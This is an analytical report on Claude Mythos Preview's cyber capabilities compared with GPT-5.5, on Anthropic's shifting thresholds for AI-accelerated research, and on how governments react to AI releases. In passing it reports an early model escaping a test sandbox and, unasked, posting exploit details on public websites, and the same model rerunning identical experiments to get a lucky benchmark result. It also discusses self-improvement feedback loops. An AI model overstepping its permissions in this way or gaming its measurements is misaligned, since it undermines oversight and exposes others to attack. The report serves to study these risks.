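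Anthropic supported the development of both benchmarks and ran its own models on them, which is a reason for some caution, but ExploitBench's creators verified the results and transcripts that Anthropic gave them.

### Why GPT-5.5 looked just as good

*How good is Mythos?*, a detailed post published on the blog Point Estimate about a month before Epoch AI's analysis, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of the cybersecurity trend and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead, at 1.36 months. That conclusion was reasonable given the results available in early May.

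One reason for the difference is that there were two versions of Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested an early version. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that this version completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

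AISI later tested the stronger version that Anthropic had given its Glasswing partners in April and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

| Simulated attack | Mythos Preview, early version | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, April version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Network with industrial equipment | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

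People who saw no gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were often looking at the early version. Ten attempts are also so few that two equally good models would differ by three or more successes on the first test about a quarter of the time. This makes AISI's results weaker evidence of a gap than ExploitBench's.

Some of the tests were also too easy to separate the models. AISI's set of shorter tasks included six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

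The two analyses disagree most clearly about CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treats this small gap as the strongest evidence against a large leap, because both scores seem to leave room for improvement. Epoch AI considers the benchmark nearly saturated. Some of the flaws have descriptions too vague to identify them, and the instructions don't make clear that a model gets no credit for using a different flaw.

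The formula that links capability to scores shows how much this matters. If the highest achievable score is M instead of 100%, the formula becomes:

α(C − D) = ln[score / (M − score)]

With M at 100%, the gap between the two models is 0.09 on this scale. If M were 84%, an invented figure, the gap would be 0.91, about ten times as large. The same two scores could therefore mean a near tie or a substantial lead, depending on how many of the tasks are impossible.

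*How good is Mythos?* also points out that GPT-5.5 cost a fifth to a quarter as much as Mythos Preview for the same amount of text. An attacker with a fixed budget might get more from GPT-5.5 on any task that both models can do, but not on tasks that only Mythos Preview can do, such as many in ExploitBench.

### More flaws, or more searching?

Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at how many flaws companies had recorded. At 21 notable organizations, the number of flaws rated high or critical was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May.

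This sounds like proof of a leap, but Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching. A simple equation shows the problem:

flaws found = spending on searches × flaws found per dollar

Hypothetically, the number of flaws found would rise to 3.6 times its old level if spending tripled and the new model found 20% more per dollar, or if spending stayed flat and the model found 3.6 times as many per dollar. Epoch AI takes higher spending seriously as an explanation for the actual increase, partly because earlier models were already good at finding flaws. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased.

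The curl project offers a useful comparison because its developers had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Those scans had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over eight to ten months. Mythos Preview then reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 176,000 lines of code. Stenberg's team decided that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug, which left one low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found flaws to a "particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

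Epoch AI infers that earlier AI tools seem to have already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. But by late May, Stenberg had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. Some of them were probably in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it, so that one scan may have missed flaws that other people found. Either way, curl gives little support to the claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws.

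Other projects had more impressive results. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. We can't tell how much of the increase came from the model without knowing how much effort Mozilla put into each search.

Mythos Preview's reports of software flaws were fairly reliable. Security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical in severity. About 91% were real, but only 62% were high or critical. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages over earlier ones in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered. Both save human effort, which had become the scarcest resource in this work.

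By May 22, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many more fixes were probably on the way, since developers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

Stenberg was under similar pressure. He received more than one security report a day, about twice the rate of 2025. He attributed the increase to researchers using AI tools in general, and wrote that all modern models were good at finding flaws. Models already on sale were enough to overwhelm a well-run project, a problem that someone worried only about Mythos Preview would have missed.

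### Two models, two receptions

Anthropic described advanced hacking skills as a danger to economies and national security, but with GPT-5.5, OpenAI described them as something to manage while selling a product. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model to people with paid ChatGPT accounts and announced its "strongest set of safeguards to date". OpenAI also let vetted security professionals use the model with fewer refusals. GPT-5.5 seems to have caused much less alarm than Mythos Preview.

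The difference in ability explains only part of this. The April version of Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits, but the public tests that showed it came out in May, so people who were alarmed on April 7 had to rely on Anthropic's word. AISI's first results for the two models looked nearly the same.

The order of the releases also mattered. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people compared it with much weaker models. By the time GPT-5.5 came out a few weeks later, they could compare it with Mythos Preview, so OpenAI seemed to be catching up even though GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of trend. GPT-5.5 would have been the first model to complete AISI's attack on a company network if OpenAI had released it first.

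Anthropic's decision to withhold the model probably did the most to shape the reaction. Companies rarely refuse to sell their best product, and giving up revenue is a more convincing warning than a press release. Withholding a model also brings publicity, as Altman complained. But the warning was informative, because later tests confirmed the leap in building exploits that Anthropic had reported.

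But the danger from a model also depends on who can use it. Criminals couldn't use Mythos Preview as long as Anthropic controlled access to it. They could pay for GPT-5.5 right away, and only its safeguards could stop them from misusing it. Judged by immediate risk, GPT-5.5 may have deserved more attention than it got, even though it was the weaker model.

The most dramatic claims about Mythos Preview also went beyond the evidence. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and didn't penalize the model for setting off alerts, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its detailed report on the model, describes a test in which an early version found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running software. This result casts doubt on the claim that the model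 could break into almost any computer on Earth.

A more modest warning has held up well. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, organizations would need to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Cheng and colleagues expected the abilities to become widely available within six to twelve months of May 2026. On that schedule, urgent preparation in April was reasonable, even though most attackers couldn't yet use the model.

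### What insiders knew first

Mythos Preview was as capable the day before its announcement as the day after. Anthropic made an early version available to its staff on February 24, after a 24-hour review to check it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Most people outside the company didn't learn what it could do until the announcement six weeks later, although by then Anthropic had talked to US officials and some partners had used the model for several weeks.

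The model could already cause trouble in that period. In one test, an early version in internal use was told to escape from a sandbox and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model also posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. There was no public alarm until Anthropic chose to describe these events in April.

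The choice of date also affects how surprising a model looks. *How good is Mythos?* notes that analysts usually date a model from its general release, but dated Mythos Preview from its announcement. On a straight trend line, dating a model a month later makes it look a month less ahead. Using the general release date makes sense for comparing products, but a model can cause harm as soon as somebody runs it.

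In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it didn't plan to release at all but which staff were using heavily for programming, generating data and other tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Model 2 seemed more powerful than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

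By November, some insiders were much more worried. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some people wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, while others thought the problems were fixable.

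Outsiders can't check most of this, because the sources are anonymous and the models are private. Insiders can also be too impressed at first. When Anthropic investigated early staff claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were real but smaller or different than they had seemed. Still, some abilities of unreleased models are publicly known. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills reports that unreleased models were behind a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

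If the companies respond by keeping their strongest models to themselves, the public will have fewer releases to react to, but the models will keep improving. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Outsiders who draw trend lines through released models would underestimate the best AI in existence and have to rely on the companies' own assessments. Those assessments are also getting harder to make. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

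## How do AI companies use past trends to decide whether a model is dangerous?

Anthropic assessed Model 2 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its AI. The policy sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards Anthropic plans for each. Most thresholds concern what a model can do. The threshold for automated AI research also depends on how fast AI is improving compared with a baseline pace, and Anthropic changed that comparison twice between February and July 2026.

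### Thresholds based on level and on pace

A model reaches the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. This test doesn't depend on how good earlier models were or what anyone forecast.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on April 2, five days before the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. Under this version, Anthropic's models cross the AI research threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

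Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one year. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, which together produce a ninefold gain. At double the pace, that year's gain would be 81-fold, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first.

By the time its models cross this threshold, Anthropic plans to have finished ambitious security projects and to be keeping logs of all critical development work, using AI to search them for threats. Anthropic promises to delay development if its models cross the threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.

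### Why speed can be dangerous in itself

A faster rate of improvement wouldn't matter much if AI companies simply reached the same abilities a little sooner. The worry is about a feedback loop, in which AI helps researchers build a better AI, which then helps them build the next one even faster. Suppose that a new generation of models takes six months to build, and that each later generation takes 20% less time than the one before. The eleventh would take less than three weeks. However many generations followed, they would all fit within 30 months:

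6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months

These numbers are invented, and shortages of chips or good ideas would eventually stop such a process. But the example shows how a modest speedup that repeats can leave people too little time to test models and build defenses.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the worst version of this threat as something like a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold gain within a year. The company treats a doubling of pace as a possible early warning, because a loop already that fast would leave little time to respond. The policy also says that faster AI research could make every other threat on its list arrive sooner.

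Another danger is that AI systems could pass their faults on to the models they build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that rare misbehavior "could compound as the models build their successors". If models did build their successors, people would have less time to notice each fault before an AI started building the next model.

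### Which pace counts as normal?

Under version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed once a model could fit two years of progress into one, with the pace of 2018–2024 as a fixed baseline. Readers could take this to mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) explained that version 3.1 was meant to clarify that only doubling the pace of AI progress counted.

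Version 3.1 also dropped the dates and instead compared the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect if AI weren't contributing significantly to research. Anthropic called the update minor, but it replaced a record of past progress with an estimate of a hypothetical pace that nobody can observe.

Dropping the dates made sense because progress had already sped up. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the recent pace is 14 points a year, 2.3 times the 6 points a year of older, non-reasoning models. A rule that used only the old pace as its baseline would be triggered even if people had made all the improvements themselves. The new comparison is a better test for the feedback loop, but it leaves much more to the company's judgment.

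Anthropic changed the comparison again in version 3.4, on July 8. Progress now has to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

Suppose that the fastest pace without AI's help was 12 points a year, and that harder problems would by now have slowed it to 7. If AI keeps progress going at 14, it has doubled the pace researchers would have managed without it. That would satisfy the doubling test in version 3.1, but version 3.4 requires 24 points a year, double the fastest pace without AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace can be evidence that the trend will continue rather than speed up. This makes sense if the aim is to detect a runaway loop, but the company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without meeting the threshold.

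Mowshowitz objects to companies changing their rules when a model may be about to cross a threshold. He wants them to honor the threshold even when they think that crossing it "should not count", because a commitment is meant to settle the response in advance. His worry is reasonable, since one of the two changes came days before Mythos Preview and the other a month before the August report. But the timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid the threshold, and the company had other reasons for deciding that Mythos Preview fell short of it.

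### Fitting two lines to Anthropic's models

Anthropic needed a way to measure pace partly because its other tests could no longer show that a model wasn't close to the threshold. Low scores on a set of automated research tasks had once shown this, but the system card for Mythos Preview reports that the model passed every mark Anthropic had set for work that takes a person eight hours, and two of the three marks for work that takes 40 hours.

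Anthropic built the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It applies the same statistical method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. The internal and public data share few models and benchmarks, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ones.

To measure acceleration, Anthropic kept only those of its own models that had set a new company record. It then chose one model as a breakpoint, fitted a straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divided the two slopes:

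slope ratio = points per year after the breakpoint / points per year before it

A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes used to calculate the lowest and highest ratios.

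| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The estimated pace for the same models therefore either falls just short of doubling or far exceeds it. The higher ratio depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, the only record-setting model after Opus 4.6. Forecasting AI Futures estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. A gain of eight points in two months is a pace of 48 points a year, about three times the earlier slope. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the pace would have been 32 points a year, about twice the earlier slope. This rough calculation doesn't reproduce Anthropic's fit, but it shows how much a release date can change the estimated pace.

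The score is also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them help measure its capability. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and called the resulting error bars "quite large". It says the slope ratio stayed relatively stable when it left out groups of models or benchmarks, but acknowledges in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method.

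Anthropic also checked whether earlier models had looked like breaks in the trend when they came out. For each past release date, it refitted the index using only the data available then. If every new model had looked like a break, the latest bend would mean little. The system card describes this check but doesn't give the result. That is a serious omission, because the similar detector that Ho and colleagues tested gave false alarms in 38% of simulations that had no acceleration.

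In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that Anthropic might be starting to speed up but that it was too early to tell. Anthropic also wrote that it didn't know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

### Why Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview fell short

Even if progress had clearly sped up, Anthropic would still have wanted to know whether AI was the cause. It gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. It called them independent, but three rely largely on what its own staff reported about their work.

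Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. In interviews, the people involved said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. The public can't check this because Anthropic withheld details that would reveal its methods, although outside reviewers received more information. More computing power might also explain part of the jump. Forecasting AI Futures quotes Ryan Greenblatt's view that larger or better pretraining was a substantial cause, but notes that his guess at the computing power used to train Mythos roughly matches the long-term trend.

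Anthropic also pointed out that the slope measures past progress, so any AI that sped up the work on Mythos Preview would have been an earlier model. This objection is sound, but it applies equally to using the slope as evidence that Mythos Preview is dangerous and to using it as reassurance. The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects, and the slope can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up work on its successors until they exist.

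Anthropic based its estimate of that future effect on a staff survey. On average (geometric mean), respondents said Mythos Preview made people about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this would less than double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. Forecasting AI Futures contrasts this with Greenblatt's estimate that a fourfold speedup of the work would make progress about 1.75 times as fast.

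We can compare the two estimates by assuming a simple relationship between productivity and progress:

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^e

A small e means that extra productivity adds little to progress.

| | Anthropic | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Implied value of e | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Progress with fourfold productivity | 1.3 times as fast | 1.75 times as fast |
| Productivity needed to double progress | 40 times | 5.6 times |

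Anthropic's estimate implied that the threshold was still far away, while Greenblatt's implied that a fairly small further improvement would reach it. The survey doesn't show which estimate is right, and its figure of four is shaky. That figure came from an informal poll on Slack, a workplace chat service, with 130 responses from people who chose to take part. They picked from fixed options after seeing an example of a 1.25-fold gain, which could have anchored their answers.

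According to the AI Futures Project, a METR study found much smaller gains, of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought those numbers were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Other internal figures are hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer now adds eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but researchers can produce far more code without learning much more.

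Finally, Anthropic cited its investigation of the early staff claims about Mythos Preview's research contributions, which found that the claims did not fully hold up. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These findings are good evidence against those particular claims, but Anthropic acknowledges that it investigated only positive claims, which could bias the results. People might also fail to notice or report many small contributions that add up to a large one.

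Anthropic relied most on its everyday experience that Mythos Preview wasn't close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one of the mistakes it cited, the model tried to speed up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. A competent researcher wouldn't do this, so the example is fairly persuasive evidence of the model's level. It is weaker evidence of how much the model speeds up research, because a model with poor judgment could still speed it up a great deal by doing the routine work.

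### METR's criticism of the February risk report

Anthropic had relied on staff judgment before. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this evidence inadequate. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so someone who thought there was a 45% chance would have given the same answer as someone who thought there was none.

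Five people initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up with the people whose answers implied low risk, so the corrections could only lower the apparent risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change their answer, but it had only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR criticized Anthropic for counting that person as a no.

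METR also disagreed with the assumption that risk stays low until AI can fully automate research. If AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analyzed the results while people chose the overall direction, research could still speed up enormously. This is a strong criticism because survey respondents were asked about AI replacing people, while the danger could come from AI making people much faster.

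METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. That evidence wasn't available when Anthropic released the model, so the conclusion could be right even if the original report didn't justify it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions. METR says it wants to move away from such vetoes.

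In Anthropic's April survey for Mythos Preview, one of the 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with participants, but this time it held no such discussions.

These five people are 28% of the participants, compared with 31% who initially gave a more worrying answer about Opus 4.6. Since Mythos Preview was much more capable, we might expect the share to have risen. The samples are tiny and the questions may have differed, which could explain why it didn't. But staff may also have come to expect more of an entry-level researcher as AI took over more of the work. If so, even a threshold based on replacing people could rise over time.

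### Comparing new models with earlier ones

Anthropic also uses its earlier models to decide how much new analysis a release needs. Under version 3.4 of the policy, it must publish an extra risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analyzed. This saves effort when a release adds nothing new, but a weaker model can still reach far more people than a stronger one that Anthropic has not released.

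The straight line through Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year. Anthropic placed Opus 4.7 about one point above that line, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Forecasting AI Futures took Opus 4.7's position as a sign that Mythos Preview had not yet sped up work on other models enough to lift them above the old trend. However, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 only nine days after Mythos Preview, which would have left little time for such an effect.

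Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so didn't set a record. The ratio can therefore stay high even when a company's next model returns to the old trend. It measures only how fast Anthropic's best models are improving, not whether the company's products in general are improving faster.

Being on trend isn't evidence that a model is safe, and Anthropic doesn't rely on the trend alone in its documents. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic considers how the model changes the latest risk report and gives five examples of the model's shortcomings relative to human researchers. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and found no sustained doubling of progress caused by AI. METR agreed that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last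 several weeks. Anthropic made a similar comparison with people when it assessed Mythos 5.1.

In the August risk report, how large Model 2's advance looks depends on the comparison. On the AECI, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz counts as about a month of progress. But on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of past research problems at Anthropic, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

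Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't train it in all the general skills that the index measures. If so, a slope fitted to a general index could stay flat while models improve quickly at AI research, the skill that matters most for this threshold. CoBench tests that skill more directly, but Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which lowers Mythos Preview's score. That may help explain why Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 appear so far behind.

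### What happens when the baseline moves

Suppose a company's models gain 12 points a year and then speed up to 24, giving a slope ratio of 2. If the company later refits its baseline to the fast period, the ratio returns to 1, even though progress is still twice as fast as it was before the speedup. The table continues this invented example.

| Period | Points a year | Ratio to a fixed baseline of 12 | Ratio to the previous period |
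|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 1 | none |
| Second | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 36 | 3 | 1.5 |

By the fourth period, progress is three times as fast as at the start, but a company that compares it only with the previous period would not see a doubling. People's sense of normal weather shifts in a similar way when unusual temperatures continue for several years.

Anthropic's measures use both kinds of baseline:

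| Measure | What Anthropic compares with | Does the baseline move? |
|---|---|---|
| Research threshold, version 3.0 | Progress in 2018–2024 | No |
| Research threshold, version 3.1 | Expected pace without significant help from AI | Yes, with the estimate |
| Research threshold, version 3.4 | That estimate and the fastest sustained pace without such help | Yes, but the record pace can only rise |
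| Slope ratio for Mythos Preview | The company's own earlier pace | Yes, as new models set records |
| Trend check for Opus 4.7 | The line through models up to Opus 4.6 | No |
| Need for an extra risk analysis | Models that Anthropic has already analyzed | Yes, with each analysis |

The slope ratio changes because Anthropic picked the three models before the latest one as its breakpoints. If it keeps choosing breakpoints this way, Mythos Preview will eventually fall before all of them and make the "before" line steeper. A later speedup would then have to be larger to produce the same ratio.

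The record pace in version 3.4 can rise only during periods when AI wasn't contributing significantly, which should stop Anthropic from treating an AI-driven speedup as normal. But Anthropic decides when AI's contribution became significant. If it wrongly attributes several fast generations of models to human research, their pace would become the new baseline that AI-driven progress has to double, making the threshold harder to reach.

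A moving baseline can still help companies detect a new acceleration in a field that has already sped up for other reasons. A ratio to an old baseline could stay above 2 for years, and companies couldn't tell from it what had changed. They can calculate both measures from the same scores.

The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 also considered both the level of AI capability and the pace of progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserved its highest category, "critical", for AI that could do the work of a superhuman research scientist or that let the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. This was a fivefold speedup over a fixed baseline, compared with the twofold speedup in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's lower category, "high", required an effect equal to giving each of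 its researchers in 2024 a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had one threshold for AI that substantially accelerated progress from historical rates and another for AI that could fully automate the work of its research teams.

### How close Anthropic may be to a doubling

In August, Anthropic judged that its models were speeding up AI development but had not yet doubled its pace. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic's report as describing the threshold as a doubling "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", which suggests that the baseline doesn't change with each new model. Axios noted that Anthropic was less sure of this judgment than of earlier ones because its own tests had saturated.

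Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that people need direct evidence from inside the companies. Any assessment of the speedup therefore depends on companies with an interest in the answer, or on reviewers they let in.

METR's November estimate was that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. That would put the company close to the doubling described in its policy. But the estimate is very uncertain, and a doubling isn't enough by itself, because the policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

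The AI Futures Project inferred from METR's estimate that the use of AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic's April estimate implies that a speedup this large would require researchers to be about 17 times as productive as they would be without AI. Under Greenblatt's conversion between productivity and progress, they would need to be a little less than four times as productive, which is about what Anthropic's staff had already reported in April. Unless productivity has risen enormously since then, either METR's estimate is too high or Anthropic underestimated how much its models would speed up research.

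## Do surprising releases change what governments do?

China, the United States and the European Union all produced new AI rules within about a year of ChatGPT's release. President Trump signed an executive order within eight weeks of Claude Mythos Preview. Surprising releases seem to make governments move faster, but several of the resulting measures were voluntary or short-lived. Officials also sometimes used whatever legal power they already had, even when it didn't fit the problem well.

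### Four theories of political attention

In 1972, long before AI became a political issue, the economist Anthony Downs described an *issue-attention cycle*. The public suddenly discovers a problem that may have existed for years and demands action, then learns how much a solution would cost and gradually loses interest. The problem often remains unsolved, but some of the agencies that governments set up during the alarm survive. If AI follows this cycle, a surprising release should cause a burst of activity that fades before anyone has dealt with the risk.

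The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills get onto the political agenda. He defined a *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Such events matter most when organized groups are ready to use them. On this theory, the same AI release could change policy in a country with prepared advocates but not in one without them.

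Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also political scientists, explained why policy tends to stay the same for years and then change abruptly, a pattern they called *punctuated equilibrium*. A small circle of officials and interest groups usually controls an issue and can block change. When many outsiders start paying attention at once, the circle loses control and policy can change a lot in a short time. A minor event can set this off if pressure has been building long enough.

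In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described *availability cascades*. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which becomes easier when they hear a claim repeatedly. Some people also hide their doubts to avoid looking callous. Alarm can therefore grow without new evidence, and governments may spend heavily on vivid dangers while neglecting less vivid ones.

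Kuran and Sunstein would suspect that a sudden, large response to an AI model was a mistake, but on Baumgartner and Jones's account it could be an overdue correction.

### The year after ChatGPT

One analysis counted AI regulatory events of every kind from 2015 to 2025 in a database its author coded by hand. The average rose from 0.15 events a month before ChatGPT's release to 1.00 a month afterwards. If the database covers those years in full, that is about 14 events in the eight years before the release and 37 in the three years after.

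Two averages can't show when the change began, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that ChatGPT changed what governments did. If the number of events had grown by 50% every year from 2015 to 2025, the averages before and after ChatGPT would differ by the same factor of almost seven, with no jump at all. Hand coding is another problem, because someone has to decide what counts as an event, and recent events are easier to find.

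The analysis also used Google searches and news coverage from GDELT, a database of articles from around the world. Its statistical tests could not establish whether public attention led to regulation or whether both rose together for some other reason. Regulation grew fastest during the period of the most positive sustained news coverage of AI, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a cascade of fear drove it. Governments may regulate a technology because it has become important, even when most of the news about it is good.

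There is better evidence that officials changed their minds. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later.

| View among local US officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
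| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

An 18-point rise in samples of this size is far too large to be due to chance. But GPT-4, image generators and other chatbots also came out between the two surveys, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. Officials may also support regulation without being ready to write it. Across the two surveys, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% thought they would probably have to make any in the next few years.

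*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes a change in the British government's approach to a sense of crisis and to talk of AI as a threat to humanity. In March 2023 the government published plans for light regulation through existing agencies. By November it had hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. In Cheung's explanation, the people who interpreted the new models played a large role. ChatGPT could have prompted a debate mostly about cheating in schools, and many countries did debate that too.

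ChatGPT also arrived while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use, with strict rules for uses such as hiring. It had no provisions for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. The final law has a chapter that requires basic transparency from the developers of these models. Developers have further duties if their model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

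ChatGPT probably wasn't the only cause of that chapter. EU governments adopted their negotiating position on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and it already contained rules for general-purpose AI that they had been working on for months. ChatGPT made the issue far more prominent and seems to have led negotiators to write more demanding rules. Those rules include a threshold based on computing power, a rough proxy for a model's capability, which applies whether or not anyone finds the model surprising.

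### Which measures lasted

| Measure | Months after ChatGPT | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | 4 | Italy lifted it after about a month |
| China's rules for generative AI services | 8 | Still in force at the end of 2025 |
| President Biden's executive order on AI | 11 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Britain's AI Safety Institute | 11 | Still testing models, under a new name |
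| Political agreement on the EU's AI Act | 12 | Became law in 2024, with later amendments |

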